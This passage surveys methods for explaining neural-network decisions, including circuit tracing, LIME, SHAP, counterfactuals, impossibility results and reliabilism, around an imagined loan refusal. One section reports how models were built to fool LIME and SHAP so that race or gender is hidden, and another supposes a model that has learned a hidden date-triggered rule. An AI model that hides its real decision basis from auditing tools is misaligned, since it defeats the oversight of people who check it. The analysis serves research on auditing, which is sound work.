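The number λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for fewer active units. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million units, but only about 235 are active at each token (a word or piece of a word). With so few active at a time, many respond to something narrow enough to name, and the researchers name them by reading the texts that activate them. Some respond to Dallas and some to Texas, while others raise the probability that the next word is "Austin".

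Next they replace the original layers with the transcoder to get a "replacement model", which is an imperfect copy of the original. For the sentence they are studying, they add error terms that make up the differences. They also hold fixed the original model's attention, the part that moves information from one word to another. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because of these corrections.

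With attention fixed, the internal features affect one another by simple addition. If feature s has activity a and its connection to feature t has weight w, then

contribution of s to t = a × w

and the sum of all the contributions that reach t determines how active t is, once the sum passes a threshold. For instance, a Dallas feature with activity 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a Texas feature would contribute 2. If one draws each contribution as an arrow, the result is an "attribution graph". Even a short sentence can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20 percent. The researchers then group related features by hand.

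The graph for the Dallas sentence contains a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a shortcut that bypasses Texas. Because the graph describes the replacement model, this is only a hypothesis about Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues tested by intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led Haiku to name other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California features, found using a sentence about Oakland, the output became "Sacramento".

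That is good evidence that the Texas features helped cause the output. It also suggests that some of the network's opacity is not "deep" in Müller's sense, since experts can overcome it.

### How much the tracing accounts for

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published examples are among these successes, and even for them the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

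Ameisen and colleagues give more precise figures for a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the corrections, their best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure for ordinary text may well differ. In one representative graph, 80 percent of the input to the nodes, weighted by importance, came from features or from the words of the prompt rather than from error terms. But only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the words. The second figure is lower because a single unexplained step breaks a path.

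Some of the failures leave out the part one would want explained. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph linked the output to the letter B but left out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because this happened in the attention, which the method holds fixed. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms. An explanation of a model's decision on an unusual loan application might have similar gaps.

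Researchers can also mislabel the features they find. Addition is a convenient test because researchers can check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had made many mistakes by relying on text examples alone. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

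Anthropic reports that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits, even for prompts of only tens of words. Outsiders can do the same for some models with public parameters, using the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Grouping the features can take a researcher one or two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do this for between 3 and 61 cents per graph. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step 97 times, but its labels were too coarse to capture how the model being studied did arithmetic.

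Cheaper labels help, but each graph explains only one token. Explaining a 300-word refusal letter would take several hundred graphs, which somebody would then have to combine into one account. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators, where each graph explains something smaller still, a single internal feature at one position and one step of the generation process.

### Studying the network without a replacement

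A replacement model might reach the same output as the original by different means. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this by splitting up the original model's parameters. They look for simple parts that add up to those parameters, such that only a few parts matter for any given token. In a language model with 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards, they found about 10,000 working parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The method also covers attention.

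If the other parts don't matter, switching them off in any combination should leave the output much the same. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in several ways. Depending on the method, the standard measure of prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02. The reduced model predicted text only as well as the original had after 8 to 27 percent of its training, but that comparison exaggerates the loss because late training brings small gains.

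They also used a program to search for the most damaging combination of supposedly irrelevant parts. The model held up moderately well through 20 rounds of this search and had broken down completely by round 160. The researchers doubt that a correct account must survive every such attack, but the breakdown makes it hard to claim that the other 98 percent of parts do nothing.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) suggests, as a working hypothesis, that researchers may not need to split anything up. In his view, the field misread the evidence for superposition, and most single units are legible, even in models with trillions of parameters. For example, the unit for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share. He reports that almost none of the units in the last layer of that early image model were easy to interpret, but that between 99 and 100 percent were after ordinary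 improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that the units of language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

Other researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with insight into a quarter of prompts, since researchers can learn something about many outputs while understanding very little of the model. A dictionary of units would not explain an output, just as knowing every word of a language doesn't tell you why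 somebody said a particular sentence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Nobody has yet fully explained how a leading model produced even one ordinary paragraph, from inputs to output.

### Arvan's impossibility argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that such research cannot succeed, however much it improves. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he argues that whatever goals developers give a language model, they cannot know whether it has learned a "misaligned" version of them until it misbehaves. His argument adapts an old puzzle about evidence. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. But every one is also "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented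 for things that are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The observations so far fit both descriptions equally well. Applied to language models, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models are so complex that researchers must infer what a model has learned largely by observing its outputs and internal activity.
2. Any observations that fit a harmless rule also fit infinitely many rules that agree with it so far and diverge from it later.
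3. So observations cannot establish which rule a model has learned.
4. So nobody can reliably interpret such a model, or reliably align it with human values.

The second premise is true, but it is equally true of aspirin, bridges and loan officers, and people rely on all three after a finite number of observations. Arvan needs a reason why finite evidence is worse for language models. He can point to their complexity, which leaves more room for odd rules. That is a fair worry, but it is a difference of degree, so he should conclude that interpretation is difficult and uncertain rather than impossible.

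A model's developers have all its parameters, whereas nobody has a complete specification of an emerald. These parameters fix the probability of every output for every possible input. The model cannot start behaving differently on a particular day unless someone changes it or its input reveals the date. Researchers can also intervene on the model as well as observe it. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that causal methods can expose failures that behavioural tests miss, and Bushnaq and colleagues' program searches for conditions under which an interpretation fails.

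This reply doesn't fully refute the premise. Researchers can have all of a model's parameters without knowing what they do for every input, and the results on computational complexity suggest that there is no quick general way to find out. A model could have learned to respond differently to documents dated 2031, and researchers who test a sample of inputs could miss it. So Arvan is right that they cannot currently exclude the possibility that a model has learned a harmful rule. But he has not shown that better methods could never make such a rule improbable enough for people to act on the model's output.

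Dunne is asking for much less than Arvan says is impossible. His question concerns one calculation on one set of facts, which has already happened and which the bank can repeat. It doesn't matter to him whether the network would treat somebody else strangely next year. Arvan's argument does give some reason to doubt the labels in an explanation, because to call a feature "Texas" is to predict that it will respond to Texas in texts nobody has checked. The mislabelled addition feature shows that such predictions can fail for ordinary reasons.

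### Causes that nobody would call reasons

Suppose the tracing succeeds. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, can explain much of how Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59. Some features favour numbers of roughly the right size, while others act like a lookup table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, these features favour 95. A teacher justifying the answer would instead say that 6 and 9 make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Her explanation shows why 95 is correct, whereas the features explain why the model output 95, and they would explain a wrong answer in a similar way if the lookup table contained a mistake. This hardly matters in arithmetic, because anyone can check the answer separately, but nobody can check Dunne's 23 percent that way.

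Suppose researchers trace his score to an internal feature that is active for applicants who are paid on Thursdays, have changed their telephone number and fill in the form in under four minutes. When they suppress the feature, his score drops from 23 to 12 percent, below the bank's cutoff. This confirms, about as well as anyone could ask, that the feature caused his refusal. But Dunne will not see this combination of traits as a reason not to lend to him. It might be a sign of real financial trouble or an accident of the bank's past data. Tracing the network further will not settle which, because the answer depends on facts about borrowers.

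The conditions in this example have names, but a network's learned representations may not match human concepts. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* lists such mismatches among the field's unsolved problems. A feature may have no description short enough for a letter, and the bank might be tempted to label it "unstable finances", which sounds like a reason but may not be what the feature responds to. If the bank used a language model and asked it for the reason, the reply would be another output whose cause somebody would have to trace.

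A causal account can still matter a great deal to whether the decision is justified. If the feature turned out to respond to pharmacy purchases, that could be enough to show that the refusal was wrong. But to show that a refusal is right, the bank would still need a normative reason, as it does for the 40 percent threshold in the decision tree.

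## Explanations computed after the output

A bank can test its neural network without understanding how it works inside. A program can change one fact on Dunne's form, record the new score and repeat this thousands of times. Post-hoc explanation methods use such trials to explain an output after the model has produced it, without changing the model. The best known are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation. They take much less work than tracing the network's internal features, but each answers a narrower question than "why did you refuse me?"

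### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a complex model near one case with a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain Dunne's 23 percent, the program would

1. treat each fact on his form as "on" if it keeps his value and "off" if another value replaces it,
2. generate several thousand altered Dunnes by switching facts off at random,
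3. run the network on each of them and record the score,
4. give each altered case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real Dunne, and
5. find the weighted sum of a few facts that best fits the recorded scores.

In symbols, it looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

f(z) is the network's score for the altered case z, and g(z) is the simple formula's score for it. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is z's distance from Dunne and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by ruling out formulas with more than a chosen number of facts. The explanation is the set of numbers in the selected formula, such as 9 points for the missed payment and 7 for the debts.

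Ribeiro and colleagues explained one output of a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered cases. They also tested whether LIME identifies the right features, using models that are readable without it and rely on at most ten features per case. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those features. This is encouraging, but the test only works where the answer is already known, so it is weak evidence about deep networks. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully. LIME can at least measure and report how badly its formula fits.

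### SHAP

SHAP divides an output among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) illustrate the rule in *Justifiability and AI* with two people who share a $20 taxi. If Alice, who has the better passenger rating, books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Each person's share is the average of the costs they add in the two orders, so Alice pays $7.50 and Bob pays $12.50.

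*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this to models by treating the features as passengers and the output as the fare. Suppose a network uses only two facts about Dunne: a missed payment and debts above 40 percent of income. The average applicant scores 10 percent, applicants with a missed payment average 14 percent, and applicants with debts that high average 13 percent. Dunne scores 23 percent.

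| Order in which the facts become known | Missed payment adds | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then debts | 4 (from 10 to 14) | 9 (from 14 to 23) |
| Debts, then missed payment | 10 (from 13 to 23) | 3 (from 10 to 13) |
| Average | 7 | 6 |

The missed payment gets 7 points and the debts get 6, which together make up the 13 points between Dunne and the average applicant. For n features, the share of feature i is

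φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs through every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the average output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. This is a good argument for Shapley values if the aim is to divide a score among features, but it doesn't show that Dunne needs the score divided.

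The shares also depend on whom the bank compares Dunne with. In a model that adds up weighted features, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If every percentage point of income spent on debts adds 0.2 points of risk, and Dunne spends 45 percent where the average applicant spends 30, his debts contribute 3 points. If the bank instead compares him with a group that spends 45 percent on average, his debts contribute nothing, although the model gives him the same score.

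Exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation, because 20 features already form more than a million sets. Programs therefore sample the sets, and they often simplify further by assuming that the features are independent, even though features such as income and debts are not.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whom a bank refuses on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

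λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real input, y′ is the output the applicant wants and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program raises λ until the new output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This makes dollars comparable with years, and it favours answers that change only a few features.

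Suppose the typical spread is $8,000 for income and 4 years for time at the current address. The program finds that Dunne's score would have fallen below the 15 percent cutoff if he had either earned $12,000 more or lived at his address for 6 years longer. Both changes have a distance of 1.5. The first suggests that the bank refused him because he earns too little, and the second that he moved too recently. Both statements are true. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, but somebody still has to choose which ones, as with the sufficient reasons for a decision tree's output.

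The explanation also depends on how the distance between inputs is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test score. They then looked for the nearest inputs that would have given one above-average student an average prediction. Without adjusting for each variable's spread, the nearest inputs with a permitted value for race included an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the adjustment, they included a grade average of 3.5 instead of 3.7 and a test score of 33.1 instead of 48.

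For several Black students, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's output depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the output was independent of race, because each counterfactual shows only one dependency.

The bank can check a counterfactual exactly, which it cannot do with a LIME or SHAP explanation. It runs the network on the changed form, and if the score is below 15 percent, the counterfactual is true of the model. This check does not establish whether a nearer change exists, whether the change is possible for a real person, or whether the bank will still use the same model when Dunne reapplies.

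### Disagreement about one output

LIME and SHAP can give different numbers for the same score. In the two-fact example, suppose that switching a fact off has the same effect in both methods. If LIME weights all four combinations of facts equally, it gives the same numbers as SHAP, 7 points for the missed payment and 6 for the debts. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, the combination with both facts off gets almost no weight, and LIME gives 10 and 9. Both pairs are correct, but the larger numbers show how far the score would fall if one fact alone were different, while the smaller ones divide up the gap between Dunne's score and the average applicant's. A letter that reports "10 points" or "7 points" is unlikely to state which of these it means.

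Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not generally produce Shapley values. Wachter and colleagues found that simple local models gave widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even for a function with only one variable.

Random sampling also makes explanations vary. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to the random choice of altered cases, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, calls instability an unavoidable consequence of replacing a complex function with a simple one. That seems too strong for instability due to sampling, which a program can reduce by generating more cases. It better describes instability due to the choice of neighbourhood or comparison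 group. More computing cannot settle that choice, and a bank could take into account how the explanation will look when making it.

### Models that conceal a feature

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest institution could do much worse. They altered models that decided purely on race or gender so that the explanations would point to a harmless feature instead. This works because LIME and SHAP rely partly on a model's outputs for artificial cases, which the model can treat differently from real people. The table gives the share of test cases in which the harmless feature displaced race or gender in the explanation.

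| Data | Concealed feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in 1,994 communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the alteration and 0 afterwards. The models built to mislead LIME still gave the same outputs as the openly discriminatory ones in every test case, but those built to mislead SHAP did so in only 75 to 91 percent of cases. When Slack and colleagues used two harmless features instead of one, they removed race from first place in SHAP's ranking in only 67 percent of the COMPAS cases and 71 percent of the communities.

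*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment, then tested combinations of LIME and SHAP against such models. Some combinations detected the bias substantially better than either method alone. This only partly solves the problem, because someone who knows which combination a regulator uses could presumably try to build a model that evades it.

A much simpler defence is to count outputs by race. The original COMPAS model gave one output to every Black defendant and the other to everybody else, so a count would have exposed it immediately. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large-scale statistics to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do. A subtler model might pass the count, but the experiment still shows that a clean LIME or SHAP report is not evidence that a model is unbiased when the institution has a motive to deceive.

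### Impossibility results

Even an honest bank with a stable explanation may be unable to infer what it wants to know. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that give each feature a number and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of the features, each feature's number depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference case to the real one.

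Suppose a model uses only income, its average score is 10 percent, and Dunne's score is 23 percent. Completeness requires the number for income to be 13, the difference between the two scores, whether earning slightly more would raise or lower his score. So Dunne cannot tell from that number which way to change his income.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone wants to decide between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near Dunne, for instance that his score rises or that it falls with some feature, and sees only the attribution. Let specificity be the probability of a correct verdict when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the probability when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

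specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat it. The proof uses two models that behave in opposite ways near Dunne and are adjusted far from him until both have the same attribution. It requires a feature that can vary around his value, a comparison group that includes people unlike him, and a type of model flexible enough to allow the adjustments. Neural networks usually meet these conditions, but linear models do not.

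A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and took 20 test cases at a time. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. LIME and two methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance, though each feature there was a single pixel, which few people would ask about.

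These mistakes can affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is invalid in general. The remedy is to run the model with the feature changed, which is how Bilodeau and colleagues obtained the correct answers for grading the methods.

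*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It also shows that attribution to whole groups can succeed. Dunne might then get one number for "income and debts together", which would be more reliable but less specific about what he should change.

### The charge of rationalisation

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object in principle to LIME, SHAP and similar methods. They argue that these methods are supposed to show the actual basis of an output but instead produce a rationalisation, a story constructed afterwards to fit the result.

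Their main example is an imaginary law school that admits applicants on their grades and entrance test scores. On 150 invented applicants, a straight-line rule makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school therefore uses the network and explains it with a straight line that fits well near the middle of the range. For a rejected applicant with a test score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. If she relies on the explanation and reapplies with a 3.0, she will be rejected again.

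LIME would fit a separate line for each applicant, but Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse. Two rejected applicants who compare their explanations may find that neither line accounts for both decisions. The school then appears to have applied a different rule to each of them, although it used neither line to make its decisions.

Babic and Cohen compare an algorithm that explains a model's output after the fact to a clerk. A prisoner asks the clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. He could equally have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts. Babic and Cohen say that an explanation algorithm cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

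The comparison fits LIME poorly in one respect, because the clerk has only a list of past decisions, whereas LIME can run the model again with only the shirt changed. If the output doesn't change, the shirt gets no weight. The comparison fits SHAP better as Lundberg and Lee define it, because their definition averages over people who share a given fact. If everyone in a blue shirt also has a diploma, knowing about the shirt raises the expected output, so the shirt receives part of the credit even though the model ignores it. Assuming that the features are independent removes this error, but the program then evaluates combinations of facts that may never occur.

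A school can also give different explanations to two applicants with different test scores without being dishonest. If the network requires higher grades at high test scores, accurate local explanations for the two have to differ. The school deceives applicants when it presents a local approximation as the rule it applied. It may be true that the model responded to grades in roughly the way described near an applicant's scores, but it is false to say that this was the formula the school used.

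Babic and Cohen also consider a reply by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield that a bank need only give a legitimate reason consistent with the facts, whether or not that reason led to the refusal. They answer that people who ask for a reason normally expect the one that led to the decision. Someone who turns down a second date by citing the other person's height, and soon afterwards is seeing somebody shorter, cannot defend the answer by saying that height is a permissible reason. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu now conclude that institutions should justify decisions without trying to explain the model. They argue that explanation methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons, which led to the decision, but provide at most normative reasons, which could justify it.

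If LIME correctly reports that race raised a score, it reveals a fact about the model that counts against the decision. But when it reports that debts raised the score, it gives only partial information about the mechanical cause, not a normative reason for the decision.

### Finding errors and guiding action

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that a practical explanation need only approximate the truth, provided it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. By this standard, the law school's line is an adequate explanation for applicants in the middle of the range but a bad one for the applicant with 175, whom it sends in the wrong direction. The argument therefore supports an approximate explanation only where somebody has checked the approximation near the case in question.

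Finding errors demands less of an explanation, which only has to prompt an investigation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Anyone who sees this can confirm the fault by searching the data, without having to trust LIME further.

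Their tests with people support this use. In one, online workers compared explanations of that model with those of a version trained on cleaned data. The original was more accurate on the old messages (94.0 against 88.6 percent) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3 against 69.0 percent). Every combination of methods for choosing and explaining the examples, each tested with 100 participants, helped people pick the better model, and LIME did better than a simpler method that removes words one at a time. In another test, workers with no training in machine learning deleted words that looked irrelevant, taking 3.6 minutes per round on average, and the retrained models became more accurate on the web pages.

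In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies on pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its outputs, first without explanations and then with the decisive parts of each picture highlighted.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
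| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, and some students might have grown suspicious without them. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, and anybody could recognise the fault once it was pointed out.

LIME's designers ran these experiments, which measure whether people can judge or repair a model, not whether they make better decisions about individuals. Lundberg and Lee's user studies measure how well explanations agree with human intuition, but an explanation can agree with intuition and still misdescribe the model. A loan officer has to spot the applicants whom a generally good model gets wrong. A test of whether LIME helps her do this would have to give some officers the score alone and others the score with an explanation, then compare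 how many of the model's mistakes each group corrects and how many of its correct outputs each group overturns.

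## Whether reliability alone can justify acting on an output

If the bank can't faithfully explain Dunne's score, it might cite the network's record of correct outputs instead. A network that is nearly always right seems worth believing even if nobody knows how it works, but it is difficult to show that its record also justifies refusing him.

### The case for reliability

Reliabilism does not require people to understand the process behind their beliefs. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see a bird land on a branch, and both correctly believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice was guessing, but the expert matched what she saw against a large store of remembered birds, so only her belief is justified. She could not describe this process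 in detail. A network trained on millions of bird photographs is in a similar position, and may be right more often than she is.

The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case for medicine. Doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works in the way that engineers can explain why a bridge will hold. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) takes London to conclude that accuracy is all that matters in choosing a medical system. If a hospital picks a less accurate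 model because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests.

The comparison with drugs supports a more demanding standard than accuracy. Aspirin's record consists of what happened to people who took it, whereas a model's accuracy is usually how often its outputs were correct on a set of test cases. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors do not.

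The philosopher Maya Krishnan, as Buijsman summarises her, considers three reasons for wanting explanations. The first is that people need explanations to be justified in believing an output, and she answers this with reliabilism. The second is that explanations are needed to detect discrimination. She replies that statistics on who gets which output can reveal it, and that developers can correct it without understanding the model. The third is that a person who disagrees with an output needs some way to weigh it against her own judgment. Krishnan thinks it is enough for that person to know which features the model considered.

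The most developed version of the view is computational reliabilism. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023), Durán argues that people can justifiably believe an algorithm's output without seeing how the algorithm works. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that recommends chemotherapy doses. They hold that doctors are justified in trusting the dose if the system is reliable.

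Reliability here means more than a high score on test cases. People must specify, code, use and maintain the algorithm with the help of "reliability indicators", which include formal methods, performance measures, expert competence and research practices. Buijsman quotes this definition from an earlier version of the view, which Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) states most recently. A system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable even if it did well on a test, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

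This wider definition excludes some bad models that would pass a simple accuracy test, but applying it can still require an explanation of the model. The face system is easy to rule out without one because faces are its only input. The model that sorted messages by religion received whole messages, and experts could not have objected to its use of the headers until LIME showed that it was using them.

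Durán's claim is about belief. Buijsman thinks that London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma get from there to permission to act by relying, without saying so, on what the political philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and even a mistaken verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. Similarly, the bank could tell Dunne that its procedure is usually right and that it applied the procedure to him as it does to everyone. However, courts rely on lawyers, evidence and appeals to get verdicts right, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour a procedure without them.

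### From a reliable output to a defensible decision

Smart and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Google, accept reliabilism about belief but deny that it is enough for decisions such as keeping someone in prison. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody understands the process.
2. A decision with serious consequences for someone needs moral justification as well.
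3. A decision is morally justified only if new facts can defeat it, the affected person can contest it, and somebody answers for it.
4. The reliability of an opaque model provides none of these things.
5. So an institution that acts on such a model's outputs must surround them with human processes that do.

They call these processes a moral "wrapper".

Acting on an output requires evidence that the process behind it is reliable, which Durán's indicators are meant to provide. Reliabilism in its simple form doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. If a bank installs a network without testing it, and the network happens to be excellent, the bank's beliefs about applicants are justified on this theory, but it is still reckless for the bank to refuse people loans on that basis.

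That decisions need moral justification too is hard to deny. Dunne's pharmacy records could make a score accurate and the refusal wrong.

The third premise is more doubtful, because being justified is not the same as being answerable. Suppose a surgeon saves an unconscious patient's life by removing his ruptured spleen, and a fire then destroys every record of who operated. Nobody can contest the operation or answer for it, but it was the right thing to do. A loan officer, on the other hand, could listen to Dunne's objections, sign the refusal and defend it before her manager, even though her real reason for it was his accent. She is answerable for a decision that is not justified. Smart and colleagues support their premise by pointing out that law, medicine and banking have rules for challenging decisions. This shows that institutions value such rules, but not that a decision can never be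 justified without them.

The premise is more convincing when applied to a policy. A bank that decides thousands of cases knows in advance that some refusals will be mistaken. If its network is right 94.3 percent of the time, it makes 57 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Suppose the bank could cheaply find 20 of them by letting people correct false entries in their files. If it doesn't do so, those 20 people can reasonably complain, and the bank can't answer them by citing its overall accuracy. On Lazar's view that power requires proper procedure, they might have a complaint even if appeals caught no errors.

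Neither a reliable model nor a readable one gives people a hearing. Smart and colleagues describe a prisoner who cannot tell a risk model about extenuating circumstances, and they blame the model's opacity. He would be no better off with Rudin's list of three rules, which is easy to read but also takes no account of such circumstances. He needs somebody with the authority to consider them. Smart and colleagues also object that a model can predict the rate of re-arrest among 10,000 prisoners but cannot explain why this man would be re-arrested. The same is true of any statistical rule, including a simple, readable one.

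Reliabilism also allows people to change their minds in light of new information. If an officer learns that the network scored the wrong man's file, she is no longer justified in believing the score, however reliable the network is in general.

So the argument gives institutions a good reason to put human processes around all statistical outputs, but less reason to demand explanations. Smart and colleagues seem to accept this, since they think calls for explainability are probably misplaced when they rest on doubts about whether to believe an output. An officer can correct a false entry, or consider a fact that the form left out, without understanding the network. But she will find it harder to respond if Dunne accepts all the facts and objects to how the network combined them.

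### Which cases the record covers

The network's reliability also depends on whose cases the bank counts. Suppose the network is right about 97 percent of 900 salaried applicants and 70 percent of 100 self-employed ones. It is then right about 943 of the 1,000 applicants, or 94.3 percent. If Dunne is self-employed, the bank can truthfully tell him that its network is 94.3 percent accurate, although it is wrong about 30 percent of self-employed applicants.

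He belongs to smaller groups too. The last column gives the approximate margin of error from having a limited number of cases.

| Group | People | Correct outputs | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 943 | 94.3% | ±1.4 points |
| Self-employed | 100 | 70 | 70% | ±9 points |
| Self-employed for under two years | 20 | 10 | 50% | ±22 points |
| Dunne alone | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 100% | none can be calculated |

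This is the reference-class problem. A smaller group resembles Dunne more closely but provides less evidence. Reliabilism faces the same difficulty, often called the generality problem. The output about Dunne came from the network, and also from the network as applied to the self-employed. Reliabilism doesn't settle which of these processes has to be reliable for belief in the output to be justified.

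One case cannot show whether a predicted default risk of 23 percent was right. At best, about 23 percent of the applicants who receive that score default. This could be true of the group as a whole even if its self-employed members default at 40 percent and the rest at 20 percent.

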